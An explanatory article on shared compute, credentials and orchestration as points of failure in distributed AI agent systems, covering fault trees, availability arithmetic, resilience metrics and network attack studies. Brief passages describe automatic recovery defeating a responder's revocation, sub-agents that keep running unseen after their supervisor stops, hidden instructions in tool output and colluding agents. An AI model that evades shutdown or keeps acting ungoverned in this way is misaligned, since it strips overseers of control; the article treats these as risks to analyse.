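# Disrupting distributed AI agent systems: shared compute, credentials and orchestration as points of failure

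## What distributed AI agents share

A distributed AI agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a common job, or side by side in one organisation, and affect each other's work. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and react to the results. Companies use groups of agents to research questions on the web, write and test code, and route customer queries. Each agent has its own instructions and its own running record of the task, but the agents often call the same model from the same company with the same access key, and keep their notes in the same place. If one of those shared things breaks, or someone tampers with it or switches it off, every agent that needs it is affected at once, and adding more agents of the same sort doesn't prevent this.

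### From one agent to many

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns a model into an agent: plan the next step, act with the available tools, observe the outcome, and repeat. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, translates the model's text into actions, such as opening a page or running a program, and returns the outcome to the model as new text. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for large language model.

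An agent has to run its model again each time it plans a step, so a long task depends on repeated access to the model service. An outage near the end can disrupt the task as much as one at the start.

A group of agents needs more parts than a single agent does. It often has an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The agents receive assignments and return findings through messages. Shared memory is any store that several agents read and write, such as a database, a folder or a code repository. Tools let the agents search, calculate or change things in other systems. Many of those systems require a credential, which is a key, token or account that proves to a service that a caller may use it. The model is usually run by a model provider, a company that answers calls to it over the network, and all of these parts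 depend on machines in data centres. Feng and colleagues group tools, model services, memory and knowledge bases as shared resources. They also include human support, which would cover one person who approves the actions of fifty agents.

The AI company Anthropic runs a research service of this sort, in which a lead agent coordinates subagents that work on parts of a question in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the lead agent first analyses the request and devises a strategy, then launches the subagents. If the lead agent fails early, the subagents therefore have nothing to do.

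Distributed agents don't always need an orchestrator, though. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having sixteen copies of the Claude model write a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) in one shared codebase. The job took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in fees for model calls. According to a simplified account in course slides from UT Austin, each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, and claimed a task by writing its name into a file and sending that file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the later one had to try again. The repository therefore coordinated the agents, as an orchestrator's messages do in other systems. Each agent also held its own copy of the code, so losing the repository would not have destroyed the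 work, but it would have stopped agents from claiming new tasks or merging their changes with the rest.

Distributed agent systems built by design are less common than the volume of research suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to each other. The main exception was coding products that launch their own worker agents. But the same firms had many agents, which interacted unintentionally through shared documents, calendars and codebases. These findings come from a small set of conversations in a fast-moving market, so they support only a rough picture. They suggest that much of the sharing is unplanned and undocumented.

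### A research service with thirteen agents

In an invented service loosely modelled on Anthropic's, one orchestrator splits a customer's long question into many small searches and hands them to twelve workers. Any eight workers can handle the load, so four are spare. The workers search with either of two interchangeable tools and write what they find into one notes store, which the orchestrator and the other workers read. All thirteen agents call one model provider with the same API key, a string of characters that proves the caller has an account.

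| Component | How many exist | How many the service needs | What relies on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 1 | The service as a whole |
| Workers | 12 | 8 | The service as a whole |
| Model provider | 1 | 1 | All thirteen agents |
| API key | 1 | 1 | All thirteen agents |
| Notes store | 1 | 1 | All thirteen agents |
| Search tools | 2 | 1 | The twelve workers |

The same list fits into one line of arithmetic. Write 1 for a component that works and 0 for one that doesn't. With O for the orchestrator, P for the provider, K for the key, N for the notes store, S₁ and S₂ for the search tools and W₁ to W₁₂ for the workers, the state of the service F is

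$$F = O \cdot P \cdot K \cdot N \cdot \max(S_1, S_2) \cdot [\,W_1 + \dots + W_{12} \ge 8\,]$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it fails. A single zero among the first four letters makes the whole product zero, so each of those four components is a single point of failure, one whose loss alone stops the service. The search term falls to zero only if both tools fail, and the worker term only if five workers do.

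The formula counts each component and the computer it runs on as one unit. This simplification is sometimes a poor one. If an operator puts all twelve workers on one computer, that computer is another shared component and should have its own row in the table.

### Who hears whom, and who needs what

Two different maps describe a system like this, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one as if it were the other.

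The message graph shows which agents' outputs enter which other agents' inputs. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication among language-model agents, uses the standard notation, in which each agent is a node and an arrow from agent i to agent j means that information flows from i to j. In the research service, arrows run from the orchestrator to each of the 12 workers and back, which makes 24. A worker also takes in another worker's output when it reads that worker's note in the notes store. If every worker reads every other worker's notes, this adds 132 arrows (12 × 11), none of which would appear in a log of direct messages.

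The dependency graph shows which agents and services need which resources to work. Here the arrows run from the thirteen agents to the provider, the key and the store, and from the workers to the search tools. Some of these needs are strict and others can be met in more than one way, so the graph also has to record conditions like "either of these two" and "any eight of these twelve".

The map of messages between workers differs from the map of what they depend on. Suppose the operator removes the shared notes, gives each worker a private store and forbids workers to write to one another. The workers can no longer influence one another through text, but all twelve still stop at their next model call if the provider rejects their shared key. The key carries no information between agents, so it does not appear on the message graph, and someone who studied only that graph would conclude that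 the workers fail separately.

Recent research distinguishes the two relations, though not always by these names. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) separates the routes by which information reaches other agents from the dependencies that govern tool calls. *AgentFlow* (2026) uses program code to build a graph of which agents exist, which tools and resources each can reach, and how they share memory. Reachability is a useful start, but an agent may be able to reach a tool it never needs.

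Logs from a running system have the opposite weakness, because they record what an agent did and in what order but not what each step relied on (Zhao, 2026, *GRADE*). For example, a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, the run fails even though every step took place in the right order. Zhao reconstructed such dependencies in six collections of agent runs, and in three of them the dependencies predicted failure better than simple counts of steps and calls. But when Zhao rewired the links at random, keeping the number of earlier steps that each step depended on, the rewired links predicted failure about as well as the real ones. The evidence that the exact links matter is therefore weak, at least for the statistical model and data used. However, the graph covers steps within one run. Dependence on standing resources is less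 doubtful, since a call without a valid key fails.

### Four arrangements

Most studies of agent groups vary the message graph. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the four arrangements that recur throughout the field.

In an independent arrangement, the agents work without contacting each other and each sends its result to an aggregator, so twelve agents need twelve links. The aggregator in the experiments only joined the results, without comparing them.

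In a centralised arrangement, all communication passes through an orchestrator over one or more rounds. There are again twelve links, but they now carry instructions as well as results. According to Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator's rules determine how to combine the workers' outputs, whether to override them, whether memory persists between rounds, and when to stop. The research service's direct messages are centralised.

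In a decentralised arrangement, every agent can write to every other, so twelve agents form 66 pairs, and the group reaches its answer through rounds of debate. The design is leaderless, meaning no fixed agent assigns the work or decides the result. Real leaderless groups may have far fewer links between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes departmental agents, one each for personnel, finance and IT, that pursue their own standing tasks, contact each other only occasionally, and may compete for limited resources.

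A hybrid arrangement keeps the orchestrator and adds a few direct links between workers, so two agents working on related parts of a question can compare findings without going through the orchestrator.

The arrangements differ in the resources they use and in how well they catch errors, but none of them determines what the agents depend on. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools to isolate the effect of communication, and they treat memory design as a separate choice. If the research service became leaderless, O would drop out of the formula, but P, K and N would remain.

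### Kinds of fault

A component of a distributed agent system can stop, slow down, return wrong output or act maliciously. Waiting for these faults to occur in a live system is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults through small interceptors placed between an agent and the tools, model, safety checks and other agents it calls. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise sorts faults by the boundary at which they enter.

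A stopped component is the easiest failure to notice. The caller gets an error or no answer, and can try again or use another component. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tests in which an agent crashes mid-task and the orchestrator should catch the failure and reassign the work.

Slowness is harder to judge, because ten seconds without a reply could mean that a service is slow or that it is down. *When Agentic Executions Fail* includes a fault that delays another agent's reply by about fifteen seconds. Whether this does any harm depends on the caller's time limit. A caller with a ten-second limit treats the reply as lost, while one with a sixty-second limit sits idle until it arrives. Engineers call it a gray failure when a component works badly but still responds, and so passes simple health checks.

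Wrong output may not raise an alarm, so *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests it separately from ordinary faults. One set of experiments uses detectable faults, such as timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed replies and stale information. Another replaces a correct tool result with one that is wrong but plausible and correctly formatted. In the research service, the spare search tool helps when the main one stops working, but not when the main one returns plausible but wrong results, because nothing prompts the worker to switch.

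A malicious component can also return wrong output, but an attacker chooses its errors for their effect and can choose new ones when defenders add a check. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* tests for instructions hidden in a tool's output and for two agents that collude on a wrong answer. It suggests countering collusion with a majority vote or an independent critic, though the vote works only while honest agents outnumber colluding ones. Reliability engineers call it a Byzantine fault when a component sends wrong or contradictory messages, whether by error or by intent.

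### Accident, attack and deliberate stopping

The kind of fault doesn't show what caused it. If the research service's API key stops working, an administrator may have let it expire, or an attacker may have copied it and used up the account's allowance. A responder (an operator, provider or authority that wants the system stopped because it is causing harm) may also have revoked the key before it expired. In each case, all thirteen agents halt at the same point with much the same error.

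After an accident, the operator wants a new key in place as fast as possible, but after a theft, a new key is of little use until someone has found out how the old one leaked. If a responder revoked the key, a service that automatically fetches a replacement and carries on defeats the revocation. Spare parts and automatic recovery protect a system from accidents and some attacks, but they can also protect it from people trying to halt it.

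The responder's choice of component also matters. Shutting down the orchestrator may leave the workers running. Reid and colleagues (2026) list sub-agents that continue, unseen and ungoverned, after their supervisor stops among the known failures of these systems. Revoking the shared key cuts off all thirteen agents if none of them has another key.

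## Single points of failure and how resilience is measured

The invented research service has four single points of failure: the orchestrator, the model provider, the API key and the notes store. They are easy to spot because the service has only thirteen agents and one short table lists its dependencies. In a larger system where nobody has recorded the dependencies, engineers need a method for finding single points of failure and a way to estimate how much time would be lost if each one failed.

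### Cut sets

Fault tree analysis, which engineers in the US aerospace and missile programmes adopted in the early 1960s, is one such method. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, describes how to start from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and work backwards through its immediate causes. If a tap gives no water, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and the analyst considers a burst main only several steps later. Working in small steps keeps the analyst from skipping a dependency. For the research service, the top event could be "no report reaches the customer". One immediate cause is that fewer than eight workers deliver notes. Their calls to the model may be failing, possibly because a key has expired. The analyst finds the key at the third step, even though it doesn't appear on the message graph.

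The analysis produces a list of cut sets, which are sets of faults that together bring about the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one fault from it would keep the system running. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member. The failures of the provider and worker 3 form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because losing the provider alone stops the system.

The research service has 797 minimal cut sets. Four have one member, one is the pair of search tools, and the other 792 are the possible groups of five workers, since losing any five leaves seven, which is too few. IEEE's *Fault trees* describes a fault tree as a drawing of a yes-or-no function of its components' states. The formula for F in the previous section is this function written as arithmetic.

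The list also depends on what counts as stopping. NENA's *Single Point of Failure*, a definition for emergency-call systems, covers only failures that take down more than half of the total system. Suppose one computer hosts five of the twelve workers. Losing it removes 42% of the workers, which is below that threshold. But the computer is still a single point of failure for the research service, which needs eight workers and would have only seven left.

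Adding a spare part can even create a single point of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues analyse two valves in parallel, at least one of which must open in each phase of an operation, while both must close at the end. If one valve won't open, the other still does, but if one won't close, the system fails. The second valve therefore makes opening more reliable and closing less reliable. Spare agents likewise help an operator who wants reports and hinder a responder who needs every agent to stop.

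### Bottlenecks, busy agents and shared causes

A bottleneck limits how fast a system works while everything is running. Suppose the service has two search tools that can each handle 30 searches a minute, and the workers could otherwise run 90. Neither tool is a single point of failure, because the service can still produce reports with only one, just more slowly. The API key doesn't slow the service down, but it is a single point of failure because the service stops without it. A speed requirement can turn a bottleneck into a single point of failure. If the service must run 50 searches a minute to meet its deadlines, losing either tool leaves it with only 30.

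An agent that communicates with many others isn't necessarily indispensable. In a debating group of twelve, where every agent writes to the other eleven, if one is lost, the remaining eleven have still seen the same discussion. An agent that communicates with only two others can matter more if no other agent does its job. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, terminated agents at random in several systems. MetaGPT, which gives each agent a fixed role in writing software, completed 70.5% of its graphical interface tasks without interference and 7.4% with random terminations.

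MA-Mesh attaches a monitor to every agent. If an agent misses a time limit or keeps failing checks on its work, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement. When agents were terminated at random, the system's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 71.1%. When Lee and colleagues added the same monitoring and replacement layer to MetaGPT, its accuracy across their fault tests rose by about 44 percentage points on average. Much of the fragility, then, came from not replacing failed agents. But all the systems ran on one OpenAI model, so an OpenAI outage would have stopped the replacements too.

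Some robustness tests leave out the indispensable agents. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested its communication layouts by making one randomly chosen "non-critical" agent give wrong answers to school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points with the paper's own layouts and by more than two points in a group where every agent talks to every other. The layouts did well, but the test didn't measure the effect of losing an agent that the group can't spare.

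A common-cause failure is an event in which several components fail together because of one shared cause, whereas a single point of failure is a component. A faulty update to the workers' instructions could disable all twelve and stop the service, even though no worker is a single point of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat a minimal cut set of identical parts, such as valves, as a warning, because one manufacturing defect could make them all fail at once. Each of the 792 groups of five workers is such a set. If the shared cause is itself a component, such as a computer that hosts every worker, the analyst can give it its own entry in the tree, where it appears as a single point of failure like the key.

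### Tolerated outages and slow providers

Suppose the workers can carry on without the notes store for an hour, because each one keeps its recent findings in a local file and uploads them later. *Availability with dependencies*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, separates hard dependencies, which a system cannot function without, from soft ones, whose absence it can tolerate for a while. The notes store is a soft dependency for the first hour and a hard one after that, so it is a single point of failure for outages longer than an hour. The definition of failure therefore needs to include a duration, as in the NASA handbook's example of a cooling system in which two of three pumps must run for 12 hours.

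With that tolerance, the effect of the store's downtime depends on how long each outage lasts. Scattered twenty-minute outages totaling 8.76 hours a year never stop the service, but a single 8.76-hour outage stops it for 7.76 hours.

The quality of the work may still suffer during the tolerated hour. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017) describes a Google system that limits network traffic according to a model of the network. If the source of that model fails, the system can use a saved copy and throttle more cautiously as the copy ages. A worker with an old copy of the notes could also keep searching, but it might repeat searches that others have finished.

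A provider that is running but slow is harder to classify. Suppose a report needs forty model calls, one after another, and the customer expects it within ten minutes. At five seconds a call, the calls take three minutes and twenty seconds. At sixty seconds a call, they take forty minutes, so every call succeeds but every report is late. Mogul and colleagues would count this as an outage. They regard a network with too little bandwidth as unavailable for practical purposes, and they want operators to define availability by performance, for instance as a number of requests per second answered within a set time. By that standard, the slow provider would not have failed if the operator had promised the report by the next morning.

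A component can also respond promptly and still do damage. Mogul and colleagues describe a router that reported a lightly used link as completely full. The traffic-control system responded by throttling servers, and it kept doing so because the reported figure never fell. Some servers risked losing network access even though every service involved was counted as up.

### The availability of the research service

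Availability is the share of time for which a component works. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on practice at Google, defines it as

$$A = \frac{\text{mean time to failure}}{\text{mean time to failure} + \text{mean time to repair}}$$

In an example from AWS, a component that fails every 150 days and takes an hour to recover has an availability of 99.97%.

Components that must all work are in series, and if they fail independently, their availabilities multiply. Assume, purely for illustration, that the provider and the orchestrator are each up 99.5% of the time, and the notes store and the credential service that checks the API key 99.9% each. Then

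$$0.995 \times 0.995 \times 0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.988$$

All four are up together 98.8% of the time, so at least one is down for about 105 hours a year. The calculation includes the provider's availability only once, although thirteen agents call it. *The Calculus of Service Availability* warns against counting a shared dependency again at each place where it appears. Multiplying by 0.995 for every agent would raise the provider's apparent downtime from 44 hours a year to more than 550.

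Spare components are in parallel, so the chance that they all fail is instead the product of their individual chances of failure. According to AWS's *Availability with redundancy*, two independent subsystems that each work 99% of the time are both down only 0.01% of the time. If the two search tools are equally reliable and independent, they cause less than an hour of downtime a year.

The workers need a longer sum, because eight of them must be up. If each worker is up 95% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that five or more are down at once is

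$$\sum_{k=5}^{12}\binom{12}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{12-k} \approx 0.00018$$

This is about 0.02%, or 1.6 hours a year. The 95% must exclude outages of the provider, the key and the store, because the series calculation already counts them. A single worker is down ten times as much as the provider, but the workers as a group add very little downtime to the service.

With these assumptions, the loss for the whole service changes with the number of workers as follows.

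| Workers | Chance that fewer than eight are up | Hours the service loses in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | about 3,020 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 205 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 107 |
| 16 | 0.000002% | 106 |

The first few spare workers help a great deal, but adding more after twelve barely helps. Going from twelve to sixteen saves about an hour and a half a year. A second provider, just as reliable and ready to take over at once, would cut the loss from 107 hours to about 64 if the two failed independently. Brooker (2023) makes the same point about computers in one data centre, where the cluster can't be more available than the data centre itself, however many machines it holds.

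AWS expects figures calculated this way to give only an order of magnitude, because dependencies often do better than their stated targets and some have no published target. According to Mogul and colleagues, unknown correlations can make a system riskier than the arithmetic suggests, and a design that tolerates failures lower down can make it safer. For example, if the workers can keep running through every outage of the notes store, the 105-hour total falls by almost nine hours. The workers' 1.6 hours is the least reliable figure because it depends entirely on the assumption that they fail independently, and they are twelve copies of the same agent. If that figure is too low, adding more copies would help little, because they would fail for the same reasons.

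### Robustness, resilience and recovery time

Availability measures only whether a system is up or down, but a group of agents can also lose part of its function. For example, a research service might keep producing reports that miss half of the relevant sources. Robustness is how much function a system keeps while parts of it are missing, and recovery time is how long it takes to return to normal. Resilience covers both, since it is how much function a system keeps or regains as its parts fail, though many papers use the word for robustness alone.

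Systems can rank differently on robustness than on total work lost. Suppose one system drops to 60% of its function and recovers in five minutes, while another drops only to 90% but stays there for six hours. The second is more robust because it drops less, but it loses the equivalent of 36 minutes of full work, compared with two minutes for the first.

*ProtocolBench* (2025) reports performance loss and recovery time separately for four protocols, the sets of rules by which agents exchange messages. In one test, agents crashed repeatedly while a group was answering questions. The group kept 98.9% of its earlier rate of finding answers with the A2A protocol and 81.3% with Agora. Recovery took about eight seconds with all four protocols, so the choice of protocol mainly affected how much performance the group lost. The rate of finding answers is a weak measure, however. It was only 14.7% for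 the A2A group even before the crashes, and *ProtocolBench* treats it as a sign that messages were getting through, not as accuracy.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) combines the depth of the loss and the speed of recovery into one score. Groups of people scored higher than groups of language-model agents in every setting. Allowing the agents to communicate raised their scores at all levels of disruption, but the scores still dropped sharply in the most severe scenarios. A combined score is useful for comparing groups, but an operator deciding whether to pay for spares or for faster repair needs the two measures separately.

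### The ResMAS measure

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, measure how much accuracy a group keeps as its agents become less reliable. All the agents get the same question. Each answers alone in the first round, then revises its answer in two further rounds after seeing the answers of the agents linked to it, and a majority vote settles the result. In every round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at error rate p, its resilience is

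$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

The integral is the group's average accuracy over all error rates from 0 to 1, and dividing by the accuracy without faults turns this into the fraction that the group keeps. A group that never lost accuracy would score 1. One whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5. Zhou and colleagues test six evenly spaced error rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of one fifth, and join the results with straight lines. The two end values then count half as much as the four between them:

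$$R \approx \frac{1}{5\,F(0)}\left(\frac{F(0)+F(1)}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{4}F\!\left(\frac{k}{5}\right)\right)$$

An invented group with accuracies of 80%, 78%, 72%, 60%, 35% and 10% at the six rates would score 0.725.

A system can have a high R and still perform poorly, because R is measured relative to the system's starting performance. One ten-agent chess layout in the paper has a resilience of 0.81 but an accuracy of 41%. R also gives equal weight to error rates of 20% and 80%, though few operators would keep running a system whose agents answered at random 80% of the time.

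The researchers built 30 random message graphs with different numbers of agents and links. The agents had to name a legal chess move for a given piece after a given series of moves. As the error rate rose, the groups continued to perform much better than a single agent, and those with more agents and more links were generally more resilient. A hierarchical group was also more resilient than a centralised one with the same instructions and the same numbers of agents and links. Rewriting each agent's instructions with one call to GPT-4o also helped.

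One pair of layouts is weak evidence for hierarchy, and a much larger, separate experiment points the other way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, a flat layout still completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.2% for a hierarchical one. Most of the advantage arose when an agent handed its evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. The evidence could arrive by a second route in the flat layout, but in the hierarchy losing that one message could make the task fail, so the message is a cut set of size one. The ResMAS agents each attempt the whole question, so no single message is essential, which may well explain why the two studies disagree.

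The rest of *ResMAS* is about designing better groups automatically. A small language model proposes layouts and learns from a second model's predictions of how resilient each will be, because measuring one ten-agent group on maths problems can take hours. Another model then rewrites each agent's instructions, using cases in which its neighbours had misled or corrected it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared the results with four other methods on maths, multiple-choice questions and chess, using ten, fifteen or twenty agents. Their method produced the most resilient groups in all 27 settings. The margin over the next best method averaged about 0.03 and ranged from 0.002 to 0.09. The largest was on chess with ten agents and twenty links, where R was 0.822 against 0.731.

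This result is partly due to the instructions. On the maths problems, a method that optimised only the layout scored between 0.48 and 0.57, while two methods that optimised only the instructions, on random layouts, scored between 0.72 and 0.85. On chess, all three scored about the same. Increasing the size of the ResMAS groups from ten agents and ten links to twenty agents and sixty links raised their maths score only slightly, from 0.813 to 0.853.

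### Faults that hit every agent at once

Each random answer in these experiments affects one agent independently of the others, so R cannot measure the effect of losing a shared resource. Twenty agents get the same score whether they share one API key or each have their own.

A small change to the fault shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that, with probability p, a corrupted model makes every agent answer at random for the whole run, and that otherwise they all work normally. The group's accuracy is then (1 − p)F(0) + pF(1), and the integral comes to

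$$R_{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{F(1)}{F(0)}\right)$$

For the invented group, which is 80% accurate with no agents faulty and 10% accurate with all of them faulty, the score R drops from 0.725 to about 0.56. More agents or better links could raise R only by changing those two accuracies. Extra agents can't outvote the faulty answers because the fault affects every agent. If the shared resource fails outright and the group returns no answer, F(1) becomes zero and R is exactly 0.5 for every layout.

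R also does not measure recovery time, because each fault lasts only one round, after which the agent works again unless it draws another fault, and nothing has to be repaired. Because faults are random, R averages the loss of marginal agents with the loss of central ones, so it is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker chooses which agent to hit.

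## Random failure and targeted attack in network studies

Since 2000, network scientists have measured how much an attacker's choice of target matters, mostly on networks with thousands of nodes. They model a system as nodes joined by links, delete some nodes along with their links, and usually measure the size of the largest connected component, which is the largest set of remaining nodes with a path between every pair. They delete nodes at random to simulate accidents and in descending order of degree (number of links) to simulate an attack.

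### Baran's three layouts

Before the deletion experiments, Paul Baran's *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared distributed networks with more centralised ones. Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, wanted a communications network that could survive enemy attacks on its nodes and links. In a centralised network, every station connects to one switching centre, so destroying the centre ends all communication. A decentralised network joins several such clusters through their centres. It doesn't rely completely on one centre, but losing a few can still end communication. A distributed network has no hierarchy, and each station links to several neighbours, so messages can be routed around damage.

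Kim and colleagues use the words differently. Their decentralised arrangement is closest to Baran's distributed network.

Extra links help only if whatever damages one redundant part is roughly independent of whatever damages the next, a condition Baran (1962) stated in *On Distributed Communications Networks*. If three routes run through the same building, for example, a fire there cuts them all. The availability calculations for spare workers rely on the same assumption of independence.

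### Removing nodes at random

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes, 20,000 links and therefore a mean degree (number of links per node) of 4. One was a random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing a link and most nodes end up with a similar number of links. The other was a scale-free network, grown by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node linking preferentially to nodes that already had many links. In a scale-free network, most nodes have few links and a handful of hubs have very many, and the share of nodes with degree k falls off as a power of k, k^(−γ).

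Randomly removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes did not change the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes. Most nodes have few links, so a random deletion usually removes one of these and barely affects the rest of the network. With further deletions, the largest connected part shrank slowly as single nodes broke off.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how much random loss a network can take. Suppose someone walks through a network by following links. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a link as a node with one, so the nodes met on the walk have a higher mean degree than nodes in general. That higher mean is

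$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. The walker uses up one link by arriving. If κ is below 2, the nodes on the walk offer less than one onward link on average and the walk soon runs out, which means that the network consists of small pieces. Deleting a random fraction f of the nodes changes κ to κ(1 − f) + f. Setting this equal to 2 gives the fraction at which the largest part breaks up:

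$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}$$

In a large random graph with mean degree 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20. This makes κ equal to 20/4 = 5 and f equal to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so the network holds together until three quarters of its nodes have failed.

Albert and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 28%, for their random graph, which had the same mean degree. That figure is hard to believe, because deleting 28% of the nodes at random leaves a random graph with mean degree 2.9, and a random graph keeps a large connected part as long as its mean degree is above 1. It is therefore safer to rely on the formula.

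A wide spread of degrees raises κ, because squaring the degrees gives hubs much more weight. Cohen and colleagues took γ to be about 2.5 for the Internet and estimated that more than 99% of its nodes would have to fail at random before it broke up. *Network Science*, a textbook by Albert-László Barabási, gives a κ of 37.91 for a map of 192,244 Internet routers, the machines that forward traffic. With that value, the formula gives a threshold of 97%.

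### A star that loses its centre

The formula can also be badly misleading. If we count only direct messages between the research service's orchestrator and its twelve workers, the message graph is a star, with one node of degree 12 and twelve of degree 1. The squared degrees add up to 156 and the degrees to 24, so κ is 6.5 and the formula gives a threshold of 82%. By this measure, the star would withstand random loss better than the random graph did.

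But removing the orchestrator, just one of the thirteen nodes, leaves the twelve workers with no links. Even random removal is riskier than the formula suggests, since deleting four nodes at random removes the orchestrator 31% of the time. Cohen and colleagues derived the threshold for large networks wired at random, but this network is a star with only thirteen nodes.

### Removing the hubs first

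When Albert and colleagues deleted the best-connected nodes first, the scale-free network's average path length doubled after 5% were removed, and the network fell apart at 18%. They also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a network controlled by one organisation. Removing 2.5% of these at random did not change path lengths, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled them, and this network broke up at about 3%. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the 6.7% with the most links were removed.

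Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give a smaller example, closer in scale to a large group of agents. They show part of the file-sharing network Gnutella, in which the largest connected group had 574 nodes. Randomly removing 20% of all nodes left 427 connected. Removing only the 22 best-connected nodes, 2.8% of the total, left 301.

*Network Science* gives estimates for ten real networks. Five of them show how widely the results differ:

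| Network | Share removed at random before it breaks up | The same, after rewiring its links at random | Share removed before it breaks up, hubs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | 92% | 84% | 16% |
| Email | 92% | 69% | 4% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 68% | 20% |
| Power grid | 61% | 63% | 20% |
| Scientific citations | 96% | 95% | 76% |

The 92% for the routers is lower than the 97% from the formula, which assumes random wiring. Much of the email network's tolerance of random loss comes from its hubs, as the drop to 69% after rewiring shows, and it is also the easiest of the five networks to break up. The citation network has a very high mean degree and survives even the loss of most of its best-connected papers. The debating group of twelve is an extreme case of this resilience, since it has no hubs and any agents left after an attack are still connected.

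Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2001), in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, explain why so few hubs are enough. Deleting a hub removes one node, but it also takes a link away from each of its many neighbours. If an attacker deletes the best-connected fraction f of a large scale-free network, the surviving nodes lose roughly this share of their links:

$$f^{\,(\gamma-2)/(\gamma-1)}$$

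With γ = 2.5, the exponent is one third. Deleting the top 1% of nodes removes about 22% of the remaining nodes' links, whereas deleting a random 1% removes 1%. These figures are approximations. In a comment on the paper, Dorogovtsev and Mendes objected that the threshold depends heavily on the number of nodes with only one link, which the approximation counts badly.

Communication suffers before the network breaks up. Cohen and colleagues found that near the breakup threshold, the typical distance across the largest connected part grows with the square root of its size, rather than with the logarithm as in a healthy network, so a hundredfold increase in size makes paths ten times as long. In a chain of agents that pass work to each other, every extra step would add delay and another chance to garble the task.

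All of this assumes that the attacker knows which nodes have the most links. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* examines what happens when the attacker has incomplete knowledge of the network. In its 6,470-node model of the Internet, the biggest hub is linked to 1,458 other nodes, and an attack that misses it is far less effective. A defender with a limited budget could therefore benefit from protecting just a few hubs. For the same reason, police trying to break up a criminal network would be much less effective if they overlooked its central figure.

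### Overload

Deletion studies of this kind leave out the work that the lost nodes were doing. Suppose four gateways, servers that pass agents' calls on to a model provider, each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails, the other three take over its calls and run at 93%, so no calls are lost. If two fail, the remaining two would need to run at 140%, so they fail too and all calls are lost. The load may also rise as the gateways fail, because callers tend to retry calls that got no answer.

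This is a cascade, a failure that causes further failures, each triggered by an earlier one. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled it for whole networks. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, and the load on a node is the number of such paths that run through it. Each node can carry its normal load plus a margin α:

$$C = (1+\alpha)\,L$$

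Here L is the node's load while everything works, and C is its capacity. After a node is deleted, traffic moves to new shortest paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails, and the traffic moves again. The gateways in the example have a margin of about 43%, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43.

In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with a margin of 20%, deleting the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while deleting a random node usually had almost no effect. In networks where every node had exactly three links, no cascade followed even with a margin of 5%. On a map of the Internet with 6,474 nodes, a targeted attack on one node could cut off more than 20% of the network even with a margin of 40%.

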